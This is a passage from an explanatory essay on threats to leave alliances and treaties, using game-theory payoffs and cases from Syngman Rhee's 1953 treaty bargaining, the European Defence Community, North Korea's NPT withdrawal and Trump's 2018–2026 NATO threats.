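Countries can get the effect of a minimum participation clause without a common treaty by making conditional commitments, in which each promises to act in a certain way if and only if others do or promise the same.

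Suppose two players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Each contribution adds 2 to both players' payoffs and takes 3 from the contributor's.

| First player's payoff | Second player contributes | Second player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First player contributes | 1 | −1 |
| First player doesn't | 2 | 0 |

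If the first player promises to contribute whatever happens, the second gets 1 by contributing and 2 by not contributing, so it doesn't contribute and the first player gets −1. If the first player promises to contribute if and only if the second does, the second gets 1 by contributing and 0 by not contributing, so it contributes. Formally, a commitment is a function from the other player's action to one's own. The unconditional promise is a constant function, so the second player's action can't affect the first's. The conditional promise copies the second player's action, so either both contribute or neither does.

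The "only if" half of a conditional promise is easier to believe than the "if" half. If the second player doesn't contribute, the first does better by not contributing either (0 is more than −1), so the "only if" half needs no enforcement. But once the second player has contributed, the first would do better by keeping its money (2 is more than 1), so the "if" half needs a law, a deposit or some other commitment device. With an exit threat, the "only if" half is often the harder one to believe, because the threatener would like to stay even if its condition isn't met.

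The second player must also know about the first's promise, and the first must be able to see whether the second contributes, or they can't respond to each other. Mistakes also do more damage in larger groups. If each of five countries has a 5% chance every year of wrongly appearing to have stopped contributing, an all-or-nothing arrangement will break down by mistake in about 23% of years.

A less obvious difficulty is that conditional promises can be circular. If two players each promise to contribute if and only if the other does, they keep their promises if both contribute, but also if neither does. Some sets of promises can't all be kept, for example when one player promises to contribute if and only if the second doesn't, and the second promises to contribute if and only if the first does.

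The players can avoid this by making their promises depend on what the others have signed instead of on what they do. Suppose each of the five countries signs the statement "I will contribute if all five of us have signed this." Once the fifth has signed, the condition is true and all of them have to contribute. Moshe Tennenholtz described a version for computer programs in 2004, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. Two players can cooperate safely if each submits the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

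If the promises bind, the five statements give the same payoffs as a treaty with a minimum participation clause of five. Each country gets 2.5 if all five sign and nothing if any refuses. If the statements required only four signatures, one country could stay out and get 4 while the others got 1.5 each, as under a treaty with a threshold of four.

American states use this method in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each member state passes a law giving its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. The laws take effect only once states with a majority of the electors have joined, so no state risks acting alone. A state that withdraws in the last six months of a president's term remains bound until the next president has qualified, so a state that dislikes the likely winner can't leave during the campaign.

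### Conceding in front of the other members

In the five-country example, the other four could keep one country from leaving by paying it a little over 1.5, which is less than the 4 they would lose if it left. But any of the four could make the same threat. If all five did, the payments would total about 7.5, and there is nobody outside the group to pay them. The others can afford to pay one member to stay only if it is different from the rest, or if the rest don't ask for the same payment.

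Stefanie Walter, a political scientist who has studied Britain's departure from the EU, calls the wider problem the accommodation dilemma. When a member wants to leave or demands special terms, the others can limit the immediate damage by accommodating it, but this may encourage more members to try the same. If they refuse, they discourage imitators but hurt themselves.

The dilemma continues after a member leaves, because the remaining members have to decide how to treat it. In the running example, suppose they can offer the leaver hard terms, which leave it with 3 and reduce their own payoffs by 10, or soft terms, which leave it with 4.5 and reduce their payoffs by 6. If no other member is considering leaving, they will choose soft terms. The threatener can foresee this, so its threat is credible, because it would get 4.5 by leaving and 4 by staying.

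Now suppose soft terms would add a 50% chance that another member leaves, with a further loss of 10. Soft terms would then reduce the others' payoffs by 11 on average, so they prefer hard terms. The threatener can expect only 3 if it leaves, so its threat is empty. The fear that other members will follow makes a concession riskier, which can make a refusal more believable. If the threatener misjudges this and leaves anyway, it ends with 3 and the others lose 10.

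After the Brexit referendum, the other EU governments insisted that Britain could not keep full access to the single market if it ended the free movement of people. The dilemma would lead us to expect this, although the governments may also have thought that market access and free movement belonged together.

The UPU's members reduced the problem by giving the main concession to everybody. Any country could set its own rates from 2021 without threatening to leave, and a large importer could do so earlier if it paid the charge. The UPU reported Hussein as saying that the agreement had averted the possible exit of one member and of "many other disappointed countries". Such a general concession is possible when members want similar things, but it is much harder when the demand is for money or protection that the others have to provide, because each further claim adds to their burden.

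## How did South Korea win a defence treaty by threatening to leave in 1953?

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a state in an alliance fears both abandonment and entrapment. Its ally may leave or fail to help when war comes, or may drag it into a war over interests it doesn't share. Guarding against one danger usually makes the other worse. A state that promises firmer support gives its ally less reason to leave, but the ally may then take more risks.

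In 1953 South Korea feared that the United States would abandon it, while the Americans worried about being entrapped in further fighting. The last American combat troops had left South Korea in June 1949. In January 1950 the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left the country off his list of places in the region that the United States would fight to defend, and that June North Korea invaded. Three years later, with China in the war and the front stuck near the old border, the Americans wanted an armistice. Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president, wanted to reunify Korea by force, and he had no guarantee that the United States would protect his country once the fighting stopped.

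Rhee seemed to have little to bargain with. His country depended on the United States for weapons, supplies and money, and his alternative to the alliance was to fight China and North Korea alone. Hwang, in *The United States – Republic of Korea Security Relationship, 1953–1960*, notes that realist theories, which explain international politics by the distribution of power, leave out the possibility that a weak ally could win large concessions from its protector. He attributes such concessions to the rivalry between the superpowers. A small state was valuable to one of them if it could put the other at a disadvantage, so it could demand a lot in return for its loyalty even if it had little else to offer.

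### The threat and the first American refusal

In July 1950 Rhee placed his forces under the American general who led the United Nations Command, the coalition defending South Korea. He could leave the coalition by taking back command of them. By April 1953 his army had 438,000 men, not counting trainees.

Rhee had already asked for a treaty without making a threat. In March 1952 he assured President Truman that he would cooperate with an armistice and suggested a mutual security pact to win over the Korean public. Acheson advised Truman not to reply, according to *Behind the Storm* (Hyun, 2015).

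In late April 1953, as the armistice talks were about to resume, Rhee's ambassador gave the State Department a much harsher warning. Rhee would withdraw his forces from the UN Command and fight on, alone if necessary, if an armistice let Chinese troops stay south of the Yalu River, Korea's border with China. This caused alarm in Washington and Tokyo, according to Korean War Online's *Leader of the Opposition*, a chapter of the US Army's official history.

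General Mark Clark, who led the UN Command from Tokyo, told the Army chief of staff in a telegram on 26 April that he couldn't tell when Rhee meant to act. If Rhee waited for a peace conference to fail, Clark could use his control of supplies to limit what the South Korean army could do. If Rhee attacked as soon as the two sides signed an armistice, UN troops might have to defend themselves against the Chinese and, briefly, the South Koreans. Clark had plans for this that went as far as placing Rhee in "protective custody", but he still thought Rhee was bluffing.

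The next day Clark went to see Rhee, who said he would withdraw his forces only as a last resort, and only after discussing it thoroughly with Clark. In his report to the chief of staff on 28 April, Clark concluded that "Rhee has been bluffing". Two days later, Rhee wrote to Clark that he would personally prefer to keep American troops in Korea "to the last", and listed a defence pact among his conditions for letting foreign troops leave.

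One of Clark's generals had suggested in mid-April that the United States offer Rhee a pact. Clark opposed offering one under pressure, but by mid-May he favoured negotiating one as soon as possible. Officials in Washington still refused. Hyun gives three of their reasons: a pact between two countries would weaken the principle that the UN as a whole was defending South Korea, Congress would be hard to persuade, and a pact would get in the way of a later deal to reunify Korea.

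On 25 May Clark and the American ambassador, Ellis Briggs, told Rhee the terms that the UN Command was offering the communists that day. They also told him that he could not have a treaty for now. They reported that the terms came as "a profound shock" to him, and he refused to promise his cooperation. Clark then warned his superiors that Rhee might free the North Korean prisoners of war who did not want to go home, and that he himself could do little to prevent it.

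The refusal lasted five days. As more warnings of trouble arrived, the secretaries of state and defense agreed that Clark could offer a treaty if he thought it might prevent a dangerous situation. Eisenhower approved this on 30 May.

### Eisenhower's offer

Rhee wrote to Eisenhower the same day, before he knew of the decision. He asked the United States to promise to come to South Korea's aid immediately, without consulting any other country. If the Americans and the communists would not accept his terms, he wanted permission to go on fighting. He made the demand public on 6 June in the *Statement by President Syngman Rhee* (1953), which called for American help that would be "automatic and instantaneous".

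By then the communists had accepted most of the UN Command's terms. In his *Letter to President Syngman Rhee of Korea* (1953), dated 6 June, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a defence treaty promptly "after the conclusion and acceptance of an armistice". The treaty would resemble those the United States already had with the Philippines and with Australia and New Zealand, and would need the Senate's consent. He also offered further economic aid if Congress would pay for it.

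When Clark brought up the treaty on 7 June, Rhee said that it was too late and that his people would fight on even if it meant suicide. In his telegram to the Joint Chiefs of Staff that day, Clark called Rhee "utterly unreasonable" and said that only Rhee knew how far he would go, "but undoubtedly he will bluff right up to the last". But Clark also said that Rhee could violate the armistice in several ways, and that the UN Command could do little to stop him. On 17 June Rhee replied to Eisenhower that he couldn't accept a pact if it meant consenting to the armistice.

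### What the release of the prisoners changed

Before dawn the next morning, about 25,000 North Korean prisoners broke out of four camps with the help of their South Korean guards. Ten days earlier, the two sides had agreed to hand over prisoners who refused to go home to a commission of neutral countries. American troops took over from the guards, but they had orders not to shoot, and the escapes continued. Of the roughly 35,400 prisoners who had refused to go home, 8,600 were left by the end of June, and 61 had died trying to get out.

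Rhee had prepared for this earlier that month by giving command of the military police to a general he trusted. He then put the camp guards under that general instead of the army's chief of staff, who answered to the UN Command. Clark accused Rhee of breaking a promise to consult him first, but Rhee had only promised to do so before withdrawing troops from the UN Command.

Before the release, American officials had been trying to judge how serious Rhee was from what he said. The release was a costly signal because it could have ruined him. Eisenhower hinted that he would make "other arrangements" if Rhee didn't accept the UN Command's authority and, according to Hyun, considered removing Rhee from power.

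The release also showed that Rhee could damage an armistice without marching north. The communist commanders asked whether the UN Command could control the South Korean government and army, and whether the armistice would cover both. Clark couldn't answer firmly without Rhee's cooperation.

But the release didn't show that Rhee would fight on alone. He avoided clashes with American troops and promised not to free Chinese or communist prisoners. The communists didn't break off the talks either. Rhee had proved that he could break one of the armistice's terms, but he might be unable to stop the other parties from signing it.

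### Two threats to leave

On 24 June Rhee announced that he had told Clark he would withdraw his forces from the UN Command if the others signed the armistice as it stood. *Army Will Leave U.N. Command*, a press report (Papers Past), quotes his letter, in which he said he was giving Clark the warning he had promised. Eisenhower sent Walter Robertson, an assistant secretary of state, to negotiate with him.

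Meanwhile, American officials were planning an exit threat of their own. On 25 June the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Clark not to commit to withdrawing completely from Korea, but allowed him to give South Korean leaders the impression that the UN Command was ready to do so. In a telegram to Clark on 29 June, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roger Kyes wrote that "There is no intention of withdrawing from Korea", then passed on ideas for making Rhee believe the opposite. Officials hoped that if Rhee still didn't give way, other South Korean politicians and officers would force a change. They also thought Rhee would probably keep bluffing as long as he saw a chance of further concessions.

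Clark agreed in his reply to the secretary of defense. It was his "firm conviction" that Rhee would bluff and delay until he understood that there was nothing more to gain, though Clark couldn't predict how far he would eventually back down. Robertson disagreed. In comments that Clark forwarded, he wrote that Rhee "is not bluffing, but is serious in his demands". He also advised against threatening to withdraw unless the United States was willing to do it, because Rhee, whom he considered a fanatic, "might well call our bluff". Clark accepted that the threat was dangerous but still thought it might help.

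So both governments were threatening to leave a coalition they wanted to keep. Clark called his senior commanders to a conference in Tokyo, partly for its effect on the South Koreans. He moved troops, slowed the flow of supplies and held back equipment for four new South Korean divisions. General Maxwell Taylor, who led the American Eighth Army in Korea, told reporters on 5 July that he could pull the UN forces out of the line if South Korea kept fighting. He compared the Eighth Army to a car with twenty cylinders and said the South Koreans would have to build a completely new one if the UN forces left.

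Robertson, meanwhile, was seeing Rhee almost every day. On 27 June he presented the American answers to Rhee's demands. According to Robertson and Clark's joint telegram, Rhee replied, "Well, the President has met all of my views", and asked for the answers in writing. Then he added new conditions. State Department records show that on 8 July his government was still asking for American "moral and material support in our fight for unification".

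That same day the communists agreed to resume the talks, even though nobody could guarantee that Rhee would cooperate. Rhee could no longer count on delaying the armistice by refusing to cooperate. Within days he gave Robertson a letter promising not to obstruct it, though with some reservations. The Army history on Korean War Online suggests that the communists' return to the talks and Clark's pressure together changed his mind. The military commanders signed the armistice on 27 July, without South Korea.

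### What each side got

| What Rhee asked for | What he got |
|---|---|
| Reunification before an armistice | Nothing beyond a promise to seek it peacefully |
| Chinese troops out of Korea before an armistice | Nothing |
| A defence treaty with automatic American help | A treaty after the armistice, without automatic help |
| A time limit on the peace conference, preferably 60 days | American agreement to walk out after 90 days without progress |
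| An army of 20 divisions | The full expansion |
| No Indian or communist personnel in South Korea | Transfer of the remaining prisoners in the demilitarised zone |
| Economic aid | Long-term aid, starting with $200 million |

The two governments signed the treaty on 1 October 1953 and ratified it the following January. It obliged them to consult if either faced a threat of attack. If either was attacked in the Pacific, the other would act in line with its own constitutional procedures (Yungblud and Sadakov, 2021, *Inclusion of the Republic of Korea in the US Defense Perimeter*). This left the American government to decide how to respond if an attack came. The treaty allowed but did not require the United States to keep troops in South Korea, and either side could end it with one year's notice. The Senate added an understanding that the treaty covered only an external armed attack, so the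 United States had no obligation to help if Rhee started a war himself.

In return, the United States wanted control over South Korea's forces. Under the terms Robertson gave Rhee on 2 July, those forces would stay under the UN commander during the peace conference and for as long afterwards as both governments thought necessary (State Department, 1953). In August, Rhee agreed to leave them under his command until the treaty came into force.

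The treaty did not come into force for more than a year. In July 1954, after the peace conference had failed, Rhee visited Washington and called on Congress to resume the war. The Americans drafted an "Agreed Minute" that offered military support and kept South Korea's forces under the UN Command. The South Koreans won a clause that would end this arrangement if the two countries' basic policies came to differ. In August, American officials decided to make no final commitments on aid until Rhee had signed the minute. The two governments signed it on 17 November 1954, and the treaty came into force the same day.

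Yungblud and Sadakov think the alliance came about on American terms. The historian Tae Gyun Park, whom they cite, argues that the minute mattered more to Eisenhower's administration than the treaty. Victor Cha, a political scientist whom Hyun quotes, believes that the United States formed the alliance partly to restrain Rhee. A state that fears entrapment would normally keep its ally at a distance, but the Americans feared that Rhee would start a war with or without an alliance, so they moved closer to him to control his army.

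### Was Rhee's threat credible?

If Rhee was threatening to fight on alone, American officials probably didn't believe him. Clark told him repeatedly that South Korea couldn't supply such a war, and a year later the State Department thought its forces could keep up active fighting for about a week. But Rhee had made it harder for himself to back down. His officials had encouraged huge demonstrations against the armistice, and the National Assembly had passed resolutions supporting him. Taylor thought he was looking for a way out that would save face. He found one by refusing to sign the armistice but promising not to obstruct it.

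Rhee's threat to cause trouble was much easier to believe than his threat to fight alone. He could free prisoners, keep neutral inspectors out or provoke a clash at the front, and none of this would hurt him nearly as much as fighting alone would. Each act carried some risk of wrecking the armistice, which made this an example of what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance".

If Rhee had carried out his threat, the damage to the United States would also have been much greater than the burden of a treaty. If the armistice failed, American soldiers would go on dying in a war that Eisenhower wanted to end. A treaty limited his freedom, but much less than it would have limited a country with no troops in Korea. The United States already planned to keep forces there and had arranged for its allies to join it in publicly warning against any new attack. So, like the partner in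 the running example, American officials could have good reason to concede even if they believed Rhee was probably bluffing.

The Americans had little reason to believe that Rhee would be satisfied. He had said that Eisenhower had met all his demands, then added new ones in June, and he was calling for war again a year later. The Americans therefore delayed the treaty until after the armistice, kept command of his army and held back aid until he signed the minute. They also kept a plan called Everready to use force against him. Its October 1953 version included bombing South Korean ammunition depots, arresting disloyal leaders and declaring martial law.

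Rhee's popularity was another source of leverage. Hyun thinks the support Rhee gained at home by freeing the prisoners ruled out replacing him in June 1953. The historian David Fields, in Engelsberg Ideas' *What Zelensky can learn from Syngman Rhee*, gives more weight to Rhee's popularity in the United States. Rhee had spent decades there campaigning for Korean independence, and he knew how to appeal to the American public and Congress over the president's head. Such support can make an ally hard to punish, even when it depends on its protector's money.

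### Would the United States have offered a treaty anyway?

According to the Army history, Rhee could have won everything he eventually got through ordinary diplomacy, and his campaign of public pressure only made it harder for the Americans to give way gracefully. Some evidence supports this view. After three years of war, American leaders thought that abandoning South Korea would damage their reputation with friends and enemies. Hyun adds that Eisenhower's growing reliance on nuclear weapons made it easier to promise to defend more countries without sending large armies. The United States signed a similar treaty with Taiwan in December 1954, so it might eventually have signed one with South Korea even without Rhee's pressure.

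But Rhee had tried ordinary diplomacy in 1952 without success. The Americans were still refusing him a treaty on 25 May 1953, and changed their minds only after he reacted badly and Clark warned of what he might do. Even in July, after Eisenhower had made his offer, an American policy paper set out the aim of a unified, neutral Korea without an American defence pact. Hyun concludes that the case for the alliance would have been "far less compelling" if Rhee hadn't threatened the armistice.

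Fields goes further and says that Eisenhower offered the treaty only when American policymakers accepted that Rhee was willing to continue the war without a guarantee. The telegrams don't support this, since Clark was still expecting Rhee to bluff when Clark delivered the offer. The Americans more likely gave way because they couldn't rule out that Rhee was serious.

Eisenhower made the offer eleven days before the prisoners were released, so the release can't explain it. The release freed most of the prisoners and probably helped Rhee keep Indian troops out of South Korea. It also gave the Americans a stronger reason to hold on to his army. Fields cites a claim in Clark's memoirs that the release delayed the armistice by nearly two months, while UN forces were suffering about 900 casualties a day.

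## How did threats by the United States and North Korea turn out?

Unlike Rhee, who was the weak partner in his alliance, the United States has been the strong partner in nearly all of its alliances, but it too has threatened to leave them. It has also faced an exit threat from North Korea, which was not its ally but belonged to the same arms control treaty.

### The European Defence Community

In September 1950, three months after the Korean War began, the United States proposed adding West German divisions to NATO, the alliance it had founded with Canada and ten European countries the year before. France was the only member to object. It instead proposed a European Defence Community (EDC), in which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would merge their forces into a single army. Fourteen of its 40 divisions would be French and 12 would be German. The six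 governments signed the treaty in May 1952, but successive French governments put off the vote in parliament.

On 14 December 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told NATO's council in Paris that without the European army the United States would have to make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its basic policies. A newspaper report of the time, *MR DULLES'S SPEECH*, noted that he set no deadline. He also didn't say what the reappraisal might conclude, but Time's *Western Europe Strong Words* interpreted his words as plainly implying that American forces might leave the continent.

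Dulles's speech upset Eisenhower. According to *Echoes for Today* (Armitage, 2005), the National Security Council had agreed earlier that month that only the president would speak publicly about troops in Europe. The American ambassador in Paris, Douglas Dillon, had warned Dulles in November that such talk could produce "resentment and stubbornness". Time reported that French headlines most often called the speech "brutal", and even the friendly newspaper *Le Figaro* called it clumsy.

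Armitage thinks the warning backfired by rallying the treaty's opponents, but this is hard to prove. Communists and the followers of de Gaulle already opposed the treaty, and the Assembly didn't vote until eight months later. Stalin's death and the Korean armistice had made a Soviet attack seem less likely, and in May 1954 France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, which left many deputies less willing to give up control of their army.

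The French also had good reason to doubt that the United States would leave. American planners thought the allies couldn't defend Western Europe without German troops, and in June 1954 Eisenhower told Churchill that they must not lose Germany, even if they lost France. Carrying out Dulles's threat would have exposed France, but also West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which had already ratified the treaty as he had asked.

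It was also unclear what the United States would do if France agreed. According to *Stuck Onshore* (2024), an article on America's failure to bring its troops home in these years, successive administrations aimed to build up France and West Germany until they could face the Soviet Union by themselves and American troops were no longer needed. Eisenhower shared this aim but wanted to keep it quiet, partly because he thought talk of redeployment could kill the EDC.

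Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the EDC the United States would get a payoff of 4 from keeping its troops in Europe and 3 from withdrawing them. With the EDC, it would get 6 from keeping them there and 7 from withdrawing them. It would then stay if France rejected the EDC and leave if France accepted it, the reverse of what Dulles said. In the same speech, Dulles called the worry that the United States would leave once the EDC was in place "a baseless fear".

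In 1954 the administration tried to strengthen the threat and reassure the French. Congress had passed the Richards Amendment, which denied military aid to EDC countries that hadn't ratified the treaty, and State Department officials recommended backing it as "shock treatment" for France. The United States also promised to keep troops in Europe, and Britain promised to put a division under an EDC commander. On 13 July Dulles told the new French prime minister, Pierre Mendès-France, that he might recommend a "peripheral" defence based on countries such as Britain, Spain, Greece and Turkey.

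Another weakness of the threat was that the French government couldn't deliver what Dulles wanted, since only the Assembly could ratify the treaty. American officials also worried that too much pressure would bring down a government that supported it. On 30 August the Assembly voted 319 to 264 to end its debate, which killed the treaty.

The next day Dulles announced that the United States would have to reappraise its policies, but the troops stayed. In the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State*, he also ruled out "any abrupt or any ill-considered action" and said Americans could not find safety in isolation.

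### How Britain filled the gap

British and American officials had met in London that July to study alternatives to the EDC, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, so Armitage's claim that the Americans had no fallback is a little too strong. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, now proposed bringing West Germany into NATO and using the Brussels Treaty, a 1948 pact between Britain and its neighbours, to limit German armaments. Nine governments met in London on 28 September to discuss his plan.

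Eden's memoir *Full Circle* (1960) describes how he and Dulles arranged the order of their speeches. Dulles spoke first and said that if the conference gave new hope of European unity, he would recommend that Eisenhower renew the pledge of support he had offered the EDC. Eden then promised to keep four British divisions and a tactical air force on the continent as long as a majority of the Brussels Treaty powers wanted them there.

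In his account of the day, Dulles told Eisenhower that the two statements, especially the British one, had made it almost impossible for France to reject a reasonable settlement (State Department, *The Secretary of State to the President*, 1954). He was nearly right, since the French Assembly voted against part of the agreements on Christmas Eve but approved them six days later. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955.

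Dulles failed to get German troops by threatening to leave, then got them by promising to stay on certain conditions. The two statements are logically close, but only the September offer, together with Eden's, made clear to the French what the United States would do once they had agreed.

The threat may still have had an effect, though on Britain instead of France. In the historian Ruane's account, the British worked hard to rescue the situation because they feared the "agonizing reappraisal". Ruane thinks they were perhaps right to take the danger seriously, though many historians have dismissed it as exaggerated. Eden remembered American isolationism in the 1930s and had long worried that the United States would tire of Europe. Dulles wrote that Churchill was very reluctant to commit troops without a matching American promise. Dulles told him such a promise was constitutionally impossible,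 but Britain committed the troops anyway.

France did rather well by refusing. At the council meeting where Dulles gave his warning, the French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, warned that the six might abandon the EDC unless it had outside "counterweight and guarantors", according to the newspaper report *CONCERN FELT IN BRITAIN*. Nine months later Britain became such a guarantor. France had to accept a German army in NATO, which it had blocked in 1950, but it got British troops on the continent and limits on German weapons.

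### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for five that already had them. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea, which joined in 1985, gave notice on 12 March 1993. According to UK Parliament's *North Korea*, the country cited the joint American and South Korean military exercise Team Spirit and a request by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for special inspections of its nuclear sites.

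The notice was formally an announcement, but North Korea soon made clear that it wanted talks with the United States and a promise that the Americans would not attack it. The treaty's other members had a lot to lose. North Korea might build a bomb, and the members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty. Extending it would be harder if a state had just left to avoid an inspection.

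Outsiders disagreed about whether North Korea wanted a deal. In the Nautilus Institute's *Dynamics of Non Proliferation in Korea*, an analyst who had visited the country that May judged that it had not yet chosen between a working nuclear arsenal and a minimal nuclear option that it could trade for better relations. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton Must Press Ahead to End North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Threat* warned of a real risk that North Korea was negotiating only to gain time.

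Talks began in New York on 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal would take effect. By 10 June the Americans expected to agree quickly on a joint statement. *VOA Note #13* (2008), a record of the talks by the American diplomat Kenneth Quinones, says that the chief North Korean negotiator, Kang Sok Ju, soon disappointed them. The two sides agreed the next day, one day before the deadline, on a statement of principles that included assurances against the threat or use of force. North Korea announced that it had decided "unilaterally" to suspend its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary".

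The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Halts Pullout From Nuclear Treaty* (1993) reported the suspension of North Korea's withdrawal as bowing to American pressure. But North Korea had not promised to let the inspectors back in, as the Heritage Foundation pointed out. Its choice to suspend its notice rather than revoke it also turned out to matter, because a state that revokes its notice has to start the notice period again if it wants to leave later. North Korea claimed to have paused the period with one day left, so it could repeat the threat at any time with almost no warning.

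The next crisis came within a year, when North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in the spring of 1994. The fuel could have given it plutonium for several bombs. The United States prepared to seek sanctions and considered an air strike. Former president Jimmy Carter visited the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, in June, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October.

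| Promise made in 1994 | What happened by early 2003 |
|---|---|
| United States: arrange two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 |
| United States: supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready | Deliveries came, often late, and stopped after November 2002 |
| United States: give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons | A joint statement in 2000 disclaimed hostile intent, but in 2002 President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" |
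| Both: move towards normal political and economic relations | The United States lifted some sanctions in 2000, but neither side opened an embassy |
| North Korea: freeze its plutonium reactors and reprocessing plant | It kept the freeze, with inspectors present, until December 2002 |
| North Korea: carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned uranium enrichment | It secretly bought enrichment equipment |
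| North Korea: stay in the NPT and eventually account for its past plutonium production | It never gave a full account, and it left |

Each government could describe its own failures as a response to the other's. The Americans fell behind schedule first. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress a few weeks after it was signed, and the administration struggled to pay for the oil. But North Korea was already seeking enrichment technology from Pakistan in the late 1990s, while American policy was still moving towards better relations, so the late reactors don't fully explain why it did so. It may have wanted insurance in case the American promises failed, or it may never have intended to give up the bomb, and its purchases are consistent with both.

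In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea over enrichment and said it had admitted to a programme, which it later denied. The fuel shipments stopped. In December North Korea said it would restart its reactor and expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) noted that members had to give 90 days' notice, but North Korea said its departure would take effect the next day, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal with one day of notice left. It also said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons, but it tested one in October 2006.

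North Korea's 1993 threat to leave the NPT did win concessions. The year before, the United States had granted it a single high-level meeting. After North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw, the United States negotiated for ten days and agreed to security assurances. Sixteen months later it offered reactors worth more than $4 billion, though South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of them. North Korea's ability to produce plutonium probably did more to win these concessions than its threat to leave the treaty. Withdrawal was alarming because of what North Korea might do afterwards, and by 1994 it could cause the same alarm through its activities at Yongbyon while still a member. The United States also benefited from the deal, because the nuclear freeze held for eight years and stopped work on two larger reactors that could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs.

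### American threats to leave NATO

Donald Trump had complained about NATO long before he became president. At its Brussels summit in July 2018, he told the other leaders that the United States might go its own way if they didn't spend more on defence. John Bolton, then his national security adviser, later wrote that Trump had come close to announcing a withdrawal that day. Instead, Trump told reporters the allies had agreed to spend much more. French president Emmanuel Macron said they had only confirmed their existing target of 2% of national income by 2024.

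In Trump's second term, the allies agreed at a summit in The Hague in June 2025 to raise defence and security spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. Trump had named that figure in January. AP's *Trump won big spending promises from NATO last year* (2026) concluded that he got what he wanted from the summit.

In the spring of 2026, Trump made different demands. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and he wanted the allies' help, including in reopening the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. They refused to join the war. Spain and Italy also kept American forces from using bases on their territory for strikes, according to VietNamNet's *NATO lo ông Trump giảm cam kết với liên minh*, which relays the American news outlet Politico. On 1 April, Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will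 It Be Its Last?* (2026) describes widespread speculation that he would announce a withdrawal in a speech that night. He didn't, and the allies still stayed out of the war.

Miller, Edelman and Slocombe (2026), in *Europes crumbling defenses*, recall that many European officials had hoped Trump would again talk more than he acted. By the summer that was harder to believe, mainly because American forces had started to leave. In June, McKay (2026), in *Trump Says He’s Done With NATO*, suggested that this time Trump might mean his threat.

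### What the law prevents and what it doesn't

The North Atlantic Treaty lets a member leave one year after notifying the American government, which keeps the treaty's records. Since December 2023 an American law has forbidden the president to withdraw without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and has barred spending on a withdrawal. Marco Rubio, then a senator and now Trump's secretary of state, was one of the law's two main sponsors.

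It is uncertain whether the law would hold. The Constitution sets out how the United States enters treaties but not how it leaves them. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end treaties. In 2020 the Justice Department argued that the president alone decides on withdrawal, and Trump left the Open Skies Treaty, an agreement on surveillance flights, without giving Congress the notice required by law. But Congress had not forbidden those withdrawals outright. It has forbidden withdrawal from NATO, so a court might treat that case differently.

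The negotiators Schelling described gained from a legislature that wouldn't let them concede. In this case, Congress has made the president's threat less believable by making it harder to carry out. In 1954 Congress made the American threat more believable, because the Richards Amendment and the mood behind it gave Europeans reason to think the United States might pull back.

However, the 2023 law covers only formal exit. Under the treaty's Article 5, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member need only take "such action as it deems necessary". The treaty doesn't oblige the United States to keep any troops in Europe, so a president could bring them home without leaving the alliance or defecting from it.

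Miller and colleagues list what the administration did. In October 2025 it announced the permanent withdrawal of about 1,000 troops from Romania. In May 2026 it cancelled the deployment of a unit with a new hypersonic missile and of an armoured brigade due to replace another, which left about 5,000 fewer soldiers in Europe. In June the Pentagon told allies to expect deeper cuts, including a third of the F-15E and F-16 fighters based there and all eight refuelling tankers. AP's *Hegseth's Brussels broadside* (2026) reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, opened a six-month review of American forces in Europe on 18 June.

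The options included removing up to 40,000 of the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe, mostly from Germany, Italy and Spain, according to Antena 3's *Pentagonul analizează retragerea a aproape o treime din forțele americane din Europa*, a Romanian report based on NBC News. The leaders of all three countries had clashed with Trump over Iran. Another law, passed in December 2025, would restrict a cut of that size. It bars the Pentagon from keeping fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days unless it first certifies to Congress that this serves American interests.

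The United States can also withhold help from others. In April 2026 Trump reportedly threatened to stop a scheme under which European countries and Canada buy American weapons for Ukraine, unless the Europeans joined a naval coalition in the Strait of Hormuz. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, reportedly talked him out of it for the time being. Both claims are third-hand, from Soha's *Khi chiến thắng khiến cả châu Âu và Ukraine bất an*, which cites a Russian newspaper's account of a Politico report.

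Partial exits have the advantages that Schelling saw in dividing a threat into steps. Each one hurts the United States much less than leaving entirely would, so the threat is easier to believe, and the president can aim it at particular countries, which Dulles could not easily do. But each troop withdrawal leaves fewer troops to withdraw later, and allies that have learned to manage without the troops that left have less to fear from the next threat.

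### What Greenland bought

Trump had said since returning to office that the United States must buy or annex Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark. In July 2026, flying home from NATO's summit in Turkey, he threatened to withdraw troops from Europe unless he got a "very good deal" on Greenland, Hallas (2026) reports in *Trump threatens troop withdrawals if deal on Greenland isn't struck*.

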